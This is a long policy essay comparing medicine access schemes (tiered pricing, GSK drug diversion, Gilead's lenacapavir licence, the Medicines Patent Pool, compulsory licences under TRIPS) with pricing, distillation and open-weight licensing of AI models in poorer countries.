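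Companies tend not to lower a drug's price until they face a competitor. Lopinavir/ritonavir was an important drug for patients whose first treatment had failed. Its owner, Abbott, set a price of $500 a year for Africa and the least developed countries in 2002 and left it there for seven years. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott had cut its price to $440.

Countries outside the lowest tier did much worse. Honduras paid $7,775 a year for the same drug in 2006, about six times what Brazil paid, although average income in Honduras was a quarter of Brazil's. Moon and colleagues think Brazil got a better price because it was a large market and could credibly threaten to issue a compulsory licence. Under the markup rule, the seller charges what it can get, so a small country with no other supplier may have to pay a lot even if it is poor.

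Inequality can keep prices high in poor countries. If a tenth of a country's people are rich and the rest can afford very little, a company may make more money by charging what the rich can pay. Fisher and Syed report that in May 2002 a common three-drug HIV treatment cost about three times as much in Colombia as in Argentina, where incomes were higher. It also cost more in Haiti than in Argentina, though Haitians earned about a tenth as much as Argentines.

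Tiered pricing did better where the market was too small to attract several manufacturers. Eli Lilly sold two drugs for resistant tuberculosis at a discount through a WHO programme that approved fewer than 50,000 treatments in nine years. One of them, cycloserine, cost $0.14 a capsule in 2001. Lilly stopped making it in 2008 after helping generic companies start production, and by 2011 the price was $0.59. The discount helped patients, but it ended when Lilly chose to leave the market.

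Vaccines have the clearest price tiers. Around 2010, GSK agreed to supply its pneumococcal vaccine to up to 72 developing countries through Gavi, an international vaccine fund, at $7 a dose, falling to $3.50. Brazil paid $16 at first, European buyers $49 to $56, and Americans $71. These prices are close to what the theory predicts, and the vaccine reached countries that could never have paid the American price. But Moon and colleagues cite an estimate that a dose cost only $1 to $3 to make, so even the lowest price may have been higher than necessary.

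Later evidence supports this. Gilead charged $84,000 in the United States for a course of its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. *Profits First, Health Second*, a 2024 commentary, says generic companies could have sold it at a profit for $150 to $300. It also reports that companies ran 53 price-reduction schemes in the mid-2010s, but 94% of the evaluations were of low or very low quality, so nobody knows whether most of the schemes worked. Companies had hardly tried charging poorer countries less for cancer drugs. In 2011, seven widely used ones cost about the same across Southeast Asia, though average incomes differed threefold or more, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*.

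### The diversion of GSK's HIV drugs

In July 2002, officials in Antwerp noticed discrepancies in some shipments of medicine. The shipping records and computer files they seized showed that traders had bought HIV drugs that GSK had discounted for Africa and sold them in Europe. McKerrow's *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs* describes 28 shipments meant for Senegal, Ivory Coast, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Guinea-Bissau. GSK had charged about $3 million for drugs that would have sold for about $18 million in Europe. Most of the drugs went to the Netherlands and Germany, and some to Britain and Switzerland.

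The scheme was simple. GSK delivered to whichever wholesaler or airport the buyer named. A company spokesman said the drugs were sent back to Europe straight from the African airports. Most were in French packaging, so they looked like ordinary European stock. GSK later sued Dowelhurst, a British wholesaler that had sold some of the drugs to hospitals. It emerged during the case that GSK had sold almost none of its African supply under contracts forbidding resale outside Africa, according to aidsmap's *Drug diversion*.

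That omission mattered in court because European trade mark law generally stops an owner from blocking the resale of goods it has already put on the European market. GSK asked for judgment without a full trial, but the court refused for the consignments that GSK might itself have first sold in Europe, as Mondaq's *When are goods first put on the market in the EEA* explains. In the 2005 settlement, GSK dropped the case and Dowelhurst, which said it had bought the drugs in good faith, made payments to HIV charities in Kenya, according to PharmaTimes' *GSK settles AIDS drug diversion case* (2005).

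People still disagree about how much the case proves. GSK said that over the previous year the traders had taken nearly a quarter of the Combivir intended for African patients (Washington Post, *HIV Drugs for Africa Diverted to Europe*, 2002). About ten years later, the law professor Kevin Outterson argued in *Will Africans steal Truvada?* that there was still no evidence of commercial-scale diversion of HIV drugs from poor countries to rich ones. He believed the GSK drugs were diverted in Europe.

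Outterson is right that traders diverted the drugs. No African patient or clinic seems to have sold any, so the case is poor evidence for the common fear that poor people will resell their medicine. But the drugs still failed to reach the patients, wherever the diversion took place. Traders also had a real incentive to divert them. Outterson and Smith (2006), in *Counterfeit Drugs*, estimate that Combivir's highest price was about 35 times its lowest, compared with 25 times for cocaine. If large-scale smuggling remained rare despite such price gaps, the ordinary controls on who may import and dispense medicines are probably much of the reason.

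### Marked boxes and red tablets

In May 2003, the European Union responded by adopting Regulation 953/2003. A company could register a medicine for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria that it sold to any of 76 poorer countries if it charged no more than a quarter of the average price in rich countries, or no more than production cost plus 15%. It then had to print a special logo on the packs. The regulation banned imports of these products into the EU, except for those travellers carried for personal use, and customs officers could hold and confiscate illegal imports.

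From 2005, GSK also gave the tablets it sold at cost a red coating, while the European ones stayed white (Pharmafile, *GSK rebrands AIDS drugs to foil illegal imports*, 2005). Recolouring several million tablets is much harder for a trader than putting them in new boxes. The colour also makes it difficult for a wholesaler to claim that it bought the drugs in good faith.

These measures cost little and didn't make the drugs less effective for patients. Their effect on diversion is harder to judge, because for years GSK was the only company to register products under the EU scheme. Generics also came to supply 80% or more of most HIV drugs in developing countries, which left fewer of GSK's pills to divert.

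### Cheaper AI subscriptions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025. It cost 399 rupees a month (about $4.60), against 1,999 rupees for the standard Plus plan. In January 2026 the company extended Go to its other markets and charged Americans $8 a month. Most of the saving for an Indian user therefore comes from choosing a more limited plan, which is now also available to Americans. Average income in the United States is about thirty times India's, but the American price for Go was less than twice the Indian one.

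A subscription at $4.60 a month costs about $55 a year, which is 2% of average income in India and 5% in a country at the top of the low-income band. This is much cheaper than the usual $20 a month, but most people in such a country would still find it expensive.

In November 2025 OpenAI began offering new Go users in India a free year. Google gave customers of the phone company Reliance Jio 18 free months of its Pro plan, and the search company Perplexity gave customers of Jio's rival Airtel a free year of its own Pro plan. These offers make commercial sense because India has hundreds of millions of internet users, some of whom will eventually pay. A company has much less reason to do the same in Burundi. Like Brazil with its HIV drugs, India gets good terms partly because sellers want its market.

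A clinic or start-up that builds its own software usually buys access by the token, where tiered pricing is rare. The main American developers generally publish one price list in dollars, so a company in Nairobi pays the same rate as one in New York. Start-ups and charities can sometimes get free credits, but these run out.

Resale is probably a large part of the reason. A personal subscription has usage limits and suits one person. Developer access comes as a key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and software anywhere can use it. If Kenyan keys cost a quarter as much as British ones, a firm in London could quickly start routing its requests through a partner in Nairobi. The seller also has less room to cut the price because each answer costs money to compute.

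### Disguised locations, shared accounts and distillation

A subscriber in Berlin who wants the Indian price can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in India. To detect this, the seller can check the payment card, the phone number or the country of the app store account. Several people can also share one login, or a reseller can open hundreds of accounts and rent them out. These practices cost the seller money, much as the resale of GSK's pills cost GSK. But unlike GSK, which couldn't disable pills it had already sold, the seller of a hosted service can close an account in seconds.

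Disguised accounts are also a security problem. Monitoring makes hosted access safer, but it doesn't work properly if the developer's records list the user as a student in Lagos when the real user is a criminal the developer has already banned. Strict identity checks would help, but they would also shut out people without a bank card or passport, who are often the people the discount is for.

Distillation is a more serious kind of leak. Someone sends a model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. In 2023 a Stanford team bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small open-weight model from Meta. The new model followed simple instructions about as well as OpenAI's but did much worse on harder work. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but whoever trains it has its weights.

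The practice has since grown much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a keen ordinary user might have.

Discounts for poorer countries make distillation cheaper, but the saving is small compared with the other costs of building a model. If each of those 16 million exchanges used 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the total bill would be $320,000. A 75% discount would cut it to $80,000, which would hardly change the decision of a company that spends millions on training. A developer worried about distillation would do better to look for groups of accounts that behave alike than to keep prices high in poorer countries.

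### A discount without the weights

A lower price only lets a customer use a hosted model more. A university in Dakar with a cheap subscription still can't run the model offline or retrain it extensively on Wolof. Developers' terms also commonly forbid customers from distilling a competing model by training it on the hosted model's answers.

Customers of a hosted AI model are also in a weaker position than patients who get discounted medicine, because they lose access the same day the company leaves their country. A clinic that has bought three months of pills can keep treating people for three months after the manufacturer leaves. The US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users regardless of the price they paid.

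A large buyer can reduce some of this risk by contract. A health ministry could, for example, ask for a price fixed for five years and a year's notice before the developer withdraws the model. These terms would protect the ministry from the sort of decision Lilly made about cycloserine, but the developer would still have to obey an order from its own government.

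## Voluntary licences limited to named countries

A country that relies on discounts still depends on one seller. A voluntary licence reduces this dependence by letting other companies make the product. The owner grants it by contract, usually for a list of named countries, and keeps the richer markets for itself. AI developers also attach licences to published weights, and some exclude countries or forbid certain uses. Their terms are similar to those of medicine licences, but they are much harder to enforce.

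### How a medicines licence works

A patent owner can license generic makers itself or go through the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit organisation that the health agency Unitaid created in 2010. The pool negotiates a licence with the owner and issues sublicences on standard terms to qualified manufacturers. A company that wants to combine several owners' HIV drugs in one pill can get the permissions from the pool.

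In July 2022 ViiV Healthcare, GSK's HIV business, licensed the Medicines Patent Pool to arrange generic production of cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV. An amended agreement (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025) added HIV treatment and let manufacturers sell to private buyers in certain "royalty countries". The treatment licence covers 133 countries, and the amendment also allowed private sales of the preventive version in ten of them, including India, Egypt and Vietnam. Royalties on private sales let an owner earn something from better-off patients without raising the price for public clinics.

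In October 2024 Gilead, an American drug company, announced that it had licensed lenacapavir, a twice-yearly HIV prevention drug, directly to six generic makers in India, Egypt and Pakistan. The standard contract, *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024), allows them to sell the drug in 120 countries without paying a royalty. It also requires Gilead to give them enough know-how to produce the drug at commercial scale.

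The makers must meet the quality standards in that package and get approval from the regulator in each country where they sell. Gilead can audit their facilities and records. If a maker fails to fix a quality problem within 90 days, Gilead can suspend its licence.

Much of the contract is meant to prevent diversion. A maker may sell to hospitals, governments and distributors, but the distributors may not sell to other distributors, and hospitals must return what they don't use. Every pack carries a serial number and a label naming the country or region it is for. Each month the maker tells Gilead who received which packs. If Gilead reasonably believes that large quantities are being diverted from a country, it can halt the maker's sales there until the two agree on a plan. There is an exception for existing patients who have no good alternative.

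The maker also owes damages for any diversion, even one it did not intend. These cover the revenue Gilead would otherwise have received, plus the cost of investigators and lawyers. Lenacapavir's American list price is $28,218 a year, and the generic will cost about $40. If a trader shipped a year's supply for 100 people to the United States, a maker that had earned $4,000 on the sale could owe up to $2.8 million. The maker therefore has a strong reason to choose its customers carefully.

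MSF's *Gilead's Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025) warns that tracing packs under these rules could expose the identity of people who need discretion, such as sex workers, and complicate care for displaced people who cross borders. Nobody yet knows how often this will happen, but keeping the drug within licensed countries does conflict with getting it to everyone who needs it.

### What the Medicines Patent Pool has achieved

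The Medicines Patent Pool's licensees had supplied 62.14 billion doses by the end of 2025, according to the pool's *From Innovation to Access* (2026). That is 168 million patient-years of treatment at about one dose a day. ViiV's 2014 licence for dolutegravir, now a standard HIV drug, has led to generic supply in 129 countries.

Between 2023 and 2025, licensees of the Medicines Patent Pool began supplying nine new products, including two COVID-19 treatments, a hepatitis B drug and an HIV tablet for children. The pool also moved into cancer drugs on a small scale. In 2025 its licensee for the leukaemia drug nilotinib supplied three countries with enough to treat about 800 patients for a year, according to the pool's *From innovation to access*.

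The pool estimates that its licences averted 62,000 deaths. It also credits the products it has licensed with averting 2.2 million deaths, but that figure assumes that patients would otherwise have had none of these products. Generic makers would often have found another way to supply them, for example in countries without a patent. The pool estimates that buyers saved $2.6 billion. These are all the pool's estimates of its own work, and its founder, Unitaid, still funds it.

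Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, also found mixed results. Licensing rose sharply as soon as a patent entered the pool, but actual sales and the number of suppliers rose much less. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the gap to the way the pool bundles countries. A manufacturer gets permission for the whole list at once, then sells only where it expects enough orders to justify registering the drug. The number of countries on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many are supplied.

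*Pharma’s expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, a researcher's account of their own study in The Conversation, reports that pooling encouraged research on HIV drugs, although owners have worried that it would weaken the reward for research. Companies outside the pool tested its drugs in new groups of patients and new combinations, while the owners could spend more on developing new drugs. But HIV drugs earn most of their revenue in rich countries, which the licences don't cover, so a licence that covered the owner's main markets might have a very different effect.

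### Lenacapavir in 2026

Gilead signed its licences before any regulator had approved lenacapavir for prevention, so the generic makers could start work early. In September 2025 funders announced agreements with two of them, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, to sell the drug for $40 a year from 2027.

On 2 November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave tentative approval to Dr. Reddy's generic lenacapavir, which means that it meets American standards but cannot be sold in the United States while Gilead's patent lasts. The approval came only 16 months after the original drug's (Cullinan, 2026, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*), and the first supplies may reach countries such as Zambia before the end of the year. Hetero has begun phased shipments to Africa, according to BioSpectrum India's *Hetero begins phased shipments of generic lenacapavir to Africa for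 HIV prevention*.

The licence was only part of the reason for this speed. Unitaid and two other health organisations gave Dr. Reddy's money and technical help. Cabotegravir also had a licence, but Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) says that affordable generic versions of it have taken years to reach many countries at scale.

Until generics arrive, Gilead has promised to supply lenacapavir at no profit to up to three million people over three years. More than 125,000 people in Africa had started the drug by November. A Gilead vice-president had said in July that the company expected 600,000 by the end of 2026 (Royo Gual, 2026, *Lenacapavir, the revolutionary HIV drug, still hasn’t reached Latin America*). A health official estimates that about 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV drugs (ABC News, 2026, *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes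 in low-income countries*), so the drug has reached only a small share of the people it is meant for.

A shortage of tablets could further slow the rollout of generic lenacapavir. People starting the drug take two tablets with their first injections and two more the next day, so clinics without tablets could have cheap injections and still be unable to enrol anyone new. In November 2026, Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign group, asked the licensed makers about their plans. One didn't intend to make the tablets, and another was months from seeking approval. Gilead replied that generic supply was now the licensees' responsibility. The licensees have little to earn from the tablets, because each new user needs only four and the licence forbids selling them as a stand-alone oral medicine.

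### The countries left out

MSF lists 26 middle-income countries and territories outside the licence, including China, Brazil, Mexico, Malaysia and Algeria. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru hosted trials of the drug. Ten of the 26 have no patent in force, but MSF thinks the contract could still stop licensees from selling there. Some licences through the pool explicitly allow sales where no patent is in force.

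Campaigners often point out that many infections occur in middle-income countries. The head of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, put the share in upper-middle-income countries at 41%, according to the European Medical Journal's *Gilead expands access to PrEP HIV candidate in 120 countries*. That figure overstates the gap in the licence because it includes South Africa, Botswana and Thailand, which the licence covers, but Brazil's problem is still serious.

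In July 2026 Brazil's health ministry offered Gilead up to $400 per treatment for its twice-yearly HIV injection, which the ministry said was up to ten times the price in comparable countries. Gilead did not accept, but the two sides kept talking and discussed production in Brazil (Bahia Notícias, *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV*). In September Gilead agreed to sell the drug through the Pan American Health Organization's purchasing funds, which gave 14 countries outside the licence a way to buy it (Everson, 2026, *Gilead and PAHO announce milestone partnership to accelerate access to HIV pre-exposure*). Make Medicines Affordable objected that the announcement gave no price, volume or delivery date (*A pathway is not access*, 2026). In November the drug was still unavailable in Brazil outside studies (Prange de Oliveira, 2026, *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien*).

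Gilead's best defence is that it might not have granted any licence if that meant giving up Brazil and Mexico, where it can hope to charge much higher prices. The poorest 120 countries would then have had no generics either. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the excluded countries should wait so long for any supply. They must again negotiate with a single seller, and some campaigners want their governments to respond with compulsory licences.

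### Paxlovid and the limits of speed

Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 drug Paxlovid to the pool in November 2021, about five weeks before American regulators authorised it. The licence covered 95 countries with just over half the world's people, but excluded Brazil, Argentina and Thailand, among others. Pfizer waived royalties for as long as WHO classed COVID-19 as an international emergency.

Four months later the pool had signed up 35 manufacturers. In May 2022 several of them agreed to charge less than $25 a course, when the US government was paying about $530. But they still had to build up production and prove that their pills worked like the original. WHO approved the first generic in December 2022, 13 months after the licence. By then vaccines and earlier infections had made most people less vulnerable, and WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023.

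This was very fast for a generic medicine, but too slow to help during the worst of the pandemic. An AI developer could move much faster, since a data centre with suitable chips can start running a new model within days of receiving the weights. Medicines are delayed largely by manufacturing and approval, but those stages also give others a chance to check what the licensee is doing.

### Licences on AI models

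Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that was free for almost everyone. The exceptions were a few large rivals with more than 700 million monthly users, which had to ask for separate permission. An accompanying policy prohibited uses such as warfare, weapons development and fraud.

In September 2024 Meta introduced a territorial limit in its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images. The licence gave no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences for several of its models.

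Gilead's licences exclude countries where it hopes to charge more. Meta and Tencent have excluded rich places whose regulations could cause them trouble, but their licences still cover nearly all poorer countries. Territorial limits in AI licences have therefore done developing countries very little harm so far.

Limits on what a model may be used for are a bigger concern for them. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, including several African ones. Its responsible-use licence forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same restrictions. The medical restriction was sensible for a fairly unreliable model, but it would probably rule out using BLOOM for a tool like the one Penda Health uses in Nairobi, however well somebody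 improved and tested the model.

These licences quickly became common. McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them by the end of 2023 (*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, 2024).

### Do people obey the terms?

Many developers don't pass on a model's licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones 35.5% of the time. Most of this is probably careless and harmless. The study covers only public projects, so it can't show how often criminals ignore a licence, but there is no reason to expect them to follow one.

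Some developers require users to fill in a form before downloading a model. To get Llama from Hugging Face, a user gives a name, date of birth, country and employer, and agrees to Meta's terms. Users can lie on the form, or avoid it by downloading the same files from pages where other people have posted them without one. Meta's licence allows users to redistribute the weights if they include a copy of the terms.

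Enforcement is weak even when a developer learns of a breach. When reports of Llama's use in Chinese military research appeared in November 2024, Meta could only say that the use was unauthorised. Within days, under political pressure at home, it announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, although its standard policy bans military uses.

No developer appears to have won a public court case over forbidden uses of an open-weight model. Suing would be difficult, partly because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them during training. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence may be only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it.

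The licence terms influence large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. They also give Hugging Face a reason to remove a model that someone has adapted for fraud. But people who are likely to do serious harm are less likely to obey the terms.

### Factories, borders and regulators

Gilead gives its licensees the legal right and the know-how to make lenacapavir, yet it can still control where most of the drug goes. Making a sterile injection takes a specialised plant, which regulators inspect before they approve the product. Customs officers can stop a shipment whose labels name another country. French hospitals normally buy only drugs that their regulator has authorised, from suppliers they know. Traders can get around these controls, as they did with GSK's HIV drugs, but they have to get physical shipments past the people who check them.

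Someone who downloads a model goes through none of these checkpoints. The weights are both the product and the means of copying it, so the user needs no factory. The file crosses borders without a customs declaration, and most countries don't require a regulator's approval to run a model privately. A large model needs a lot of computing power, but a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on its chips.

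A generic maker also risks ruinous damages and the loss of future licences if it breaks its licence terms. An anonymous user who already has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer, so the threat of ending the licence is unlikely to deter them.

Damages are also a better remedy for diverted medicines than for diverted AI models, because they can compensate a medicine's owner for lost sales. If someone used a diverted model to shut down a hospital, paying the developer would not help the patients, and a small licensee could not pay for all the harm.

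### Could AI have a patent pool?

The closest official proposal is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. It recommended a global fund that would offer poorer countries shared computing power and a repository of models and data. This is more like a public library than the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates access to products that their owners would otherwise keep to themselves.

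An AI pool would achieve little by collecting patents, because permission to use a closed model doesn't include access to its weights. The pool would need the weights or a right to hosted access.

A developer could license a few data centres in, say, Kenya, India and Brazil to run its model, much as the Medicines Patent Pool licenses factories. The developer would give them the weights, and they would serve users in named countries at a low price. They would also check who the users were and keep records for the developer to audit. Users who broke the rules would lose access. A health ministry could keep its data in the region. Amazon and Google already run Anthropic's models for their customers under similar commercial arrangements, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's.

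Every extra host is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2% chance of a leak each year and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak over three years is then about 6% with one host and about 45% with ten. The Medicines Patent Pool can add manufacturers to increase competition because a leak at one factory is limited to what that factory makes. An AI pool would have to keep the number of hosts small and so give up much of that competition.

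AI developers would also gain less from a pool than drug companies do. A drug company that licenses generic makers avoids having to register and supply its product in dozens of small markets, and it improves its reputation while losing few sales. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Breaking new ground* reports that the pool now tries to measure these benefits and uses the results to persuade companies. An AI developer can already serve most small markets over the internet from its existing data centres. A pool would mainly bring it customers whose data must stay in their region, and perhaps users who would otherwise choose a rival's open model. Few developers would risk the weights of their best model for these gains.

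Developers might agree to license a model a year or so behind the frontier, because they would lose less if it were stolen. But by then a similar open-weight model may exist, which a data centre can run without anyone's permission. The pool's licence would be worth having only for a model clearly better than the open ones but not so dangerous that a leak would be intolerable. There may be few such models at any one time.

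Funding for computing would help in more cases. The generic manufacturers of lenacapavir had the prospect of large international buyers as well as a licence, and a data centre in Nairobi would need similar assurance of demand before buying expensive chips. A fund that paid for hosting could start with models whose weights are already public and add closed models if their developers agreed. Clinics and universities could at least use the public models while negotiations continued.

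## Compulsory licences and whether they could reach model weights

A country left out of a voluntary licence can still get a generic medicine if its government issues a compulsory licence. Governments did this about 90 times between 2001 and 2024, and the savings were usually large where price records exist. Compulsory licences would probably do little for a country that wanted a closed AI model, because they apply to patents and the developer protects its weights by keeping them secret.

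### What Article 31 allows

Article 31 of TRIPS leaves each government free to decide what justifies a compulsory licence. A high price or a shortage is enough if national law allows it. A country does not have to declare an emergency first, although many people believe it does. The WTO's *Doha Declaration* (2001) confirms that each member has "the freedom to determine the grounds upon which such licences are granted".

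An applicant for a compulsory licence must normally first ask the patent owner for permission on reasonable commercial terms and allow a reasonable time for an answer. A government can waive this step to save time in an emergency. It can also do so when it is correcting anti-competitive behaviour or when the use is public and non-commercial, such as supplying state hospitals.

The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration", but TRIPS sets no percentage. Thailand chose royalties of 0.5% to 2% of sales, Brazil 1.5%, and India eventually 7%. The owner can keep selling its own product and can ask a court or another independent body to review the licence and the royalty. The government must be able to end the licence once the reasons for it no longer apply.

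Production under a compulsory licence has to be mainly for the domestic market. This suits Brazil, which has its own drug factories, but it is a problem for a country that needs a foreign manufacturer. The rules are stricter for patents on semiconductor technology, which a government can license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. It therefore couldn't let a private company copy patented AI chips just because the originals are too expensive.

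The least developed countries need not enforce drug patents until 2033, and they can put off applying most of TRIPS until July 2034.

### Canada's shipment to Rwanda

In the Doha Declaration, WTO members recognised that countries without drug factories could have trouble using compulsory licences, and promised an "expeditious solution". They agreed on one in 2003 and made it a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017, as Article 31bis.

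The importing country first tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also establish that it can't make enough of the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the country normally has to issue its own compulsory licence. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make only the amount needed and to export all of it. Before shipping, the manufacturer must mark the product so people can recognise it, and publish the quantities and markings on a website.

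Only one shipment programme has ever gone through. Apotex, a Canadian generic maker, developed a pill that combined three HIV drugs, and Canada's regulator finished reviewing it in June 2006. No country had yet asked for it. A 2010 Canadian statement to the WTO, published by the campaign group KEI, gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences; Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
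| September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence and gets it 15 days later |
| October 2007 | Rwanda invites bids from suppliers |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6.8 million tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7.6 million |

At two tablets a day, the full order would have treated more than 21,000 people for a year, according to the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network. Apotex charged 19.5 US cents a tablet, or about $142 per patient a year. PharmaTimes' *Canadian "drugs for Africa" programme "unworkable"* reports that Apotex said this price only covered its costs, and that the three brand-name drugs would have cost about $6 a dose.

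Apotex called the process unworkable. The Canadian government replied that its own procedures had taken just over two months out of three and a half years. The official steps were quick, but this is a weak defence because Apotex had to develop a drug before it had a customer, get permission to supply one country, and then still bid for the order, all for no profit. A bill to simplify the Canadian system passed the lower house in March 2011, but stalled in the Senate and died when an election was called, according to *Past Fame, Present Frames and Future Flagship*.

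Other attempts did not get as far. Ghana considered using the route in 2005 but bought its HIV drugs on the open market. Nepal asked for a cancer drug in 2008, and the Indian company that had applied to supply it withdrew after the patent owner sued. In 2021 Bolivia wanted 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine from a Canadian manufacturer, but Canada never added the vaccine to the list of products its law allows companies to export this way.

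Weber and Mills (2010), in *A one-time-only combination*, blame fear of retaliation, since a country has to announce its plans publicly before it gets anything. Igbokwe and Tosato, in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, disagree, pointing out that governments regularly issue licences for their own markets, which should provoke the same reaction. They blame the paperwork and the small orders instead. The economic explanation seems stronger because it accounts for the manufacturers' reluctance as well as the governments'. But Brazil can withstand American pressure better than Nepal can, so fear may still deter the poorest countries. For many years they also had the easier option of buying from Indian companies that needed no licence.

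### Prices before and after a licence

Licences for a country's own market have a much better record. The prices below are approximate and cover a year's treatment.

| Country and year | Drug | Owner's price | Generic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 2006 | efavirenz (HIV) | $470 | $220 |
| Brazil, 2007 | efavirenz (HIV) | $580 | $165 |
| India, 2012 | sorafenib (cancer) | $67,000 | $2,100 |
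| Colombia, 2024 | dolutegravir (HIV) | $1,200 | $44 |

Between 2006 and 2008, Thailand announced compulsory licences on seven drugs for HIV, heart disease and cancer. *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025) cites estimates that the licences saved the government about $370 million and gave another 84,158 patients access to the drugs over five years. The government never had to use the licence on the leukaemia drug imatinib, because the drug's owner agreed to give it away.

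Brazil had threatened to issue compulsory licences several times before it issued one. Merck offered to cut the price of efavirenz by 30%, but Indian generics still cost less than half the reduced price. Brazil imported the generics at first, because its state laboratory took almost two years to start supplying the drug.

India's patent office found that Bayer was supplying sorafenib to only about 2% of the patients who needed it. It granted an Indian company, Natco, a compulsory licence to sell the drug for 97% less. A year's supply still cost more than the average Indian earned, so most patients who had to pay for it themselves could not afford it. The patent office rejected some later applications, including one in 2013 for the leukaemia drug dasatinib.

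ViiV's voluntary licence for dolutegravir did not cover Colombia. In 2023 the Colombian government declared that access to the drug was in the public interest, and the following year it issued a compulsory licence. Official studies had predicted savings of up to 90%. ViiV opposed the licence and then appealed. It is too early to judge how many more people will get treatment.

A review of 24 cases, also cited by Baker, found that prices fell by 66% to 74% on average. The true average may be lower, because researchers can only count cases with recorded prices, and governments are more likely to publicise successes.

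### Retaliation and bargaining

Thailand faced retaliation for its licences. Abbott, which owned one of the HIV drugs, withdrew several new medicines that were awaiting approval there, including treatments for kidney disease and high blood pressure. The US government put Thailand on a list of countries it accused of protecting intellectual property badly, and ended duty-free entry for some Thai exports. Nobody brought a case at the WTO, and the head of the World Health Organization confirmed that the licences were legal.

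Colombia faced a worse threat in 2016, when it was considering a licence on imatinib. American officials warned that the United States might withdraw support for the country's peace process, and Colombia capped the drug's price instead of issuing the licence. Igbokwe and Tosato think that such hostility has become rarer since the campaigns of the 2000s embarrassed the companies and governments responsible. They may be right, but the Colombian case still gives health ministers good reason to be careful.

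Governments can also use the threat of a compulsory licence to win concessions from patent owners. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, counted every known case between 2001 and 2024 in which a government issued or announced a compulsory licence, or somebody formally asked for one. Of the 149 cases, 91 led to a licence. In another 23, the patent owner made an offer that persuaded the government not to issue one. Fourteen of these offers were discounts, eight were voluntary licences and one was a donation.

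An earlier count by Son and Lee, cited by Igbokwe and Tosato, found 108 attempts, of which 53 produced a licence, 34 produced a price cut or voluntary licence, and 21 produced nothing. In both this count and the one by Dunn and colleagues, roughly four in five attempts got some result. However, some patent owners might have cut prices or offered voluntary licences anyway, and issuing a licence does not prove that any medicine was delivered. The success rate also depends on who asks. Patients' groups and other campaigners made 32 of the requests that Dunn and colleagues counted, and only three led to a licence.

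Rich countries use these powers too. Their share of cases rose from 15% in 2005–14 to 54% in 2015–24, mostly because of COVID-19 and expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases. The United States threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin during the anthrax attacks of 2001, and got the price down from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet. American law lets the government use any patent without the owner's permission, as long as it pays compensation. The government used this law to shield dozens of contractors from patent claims during the pandemic. Dunn, quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *Research reveals legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access* (2026), says rich countries appear to be using the tools while trying to stop poorer ones from doing the same.

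### Does compulsory licensing discourage research?

The drug industry mainly objects to compulsory licences because companies will invest less in research if governments can override the patents that pay for it. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that uncertainty about patents can affect where companies invest and whether they share technology with local partners. It argues that voluntary licences work better because they usually come with technical help.

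Historical evidence gives little support to the claim that compulsory licensing discourages innovation. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned patents and licensed them to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) found that American inventors went on to produce about 20% more patents in the affected fields of chemistry. *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation?* (Chien, 2003) found no general fall in patenting among drug companies that American regulators had forced to license patents in the 1980s and 1990s.

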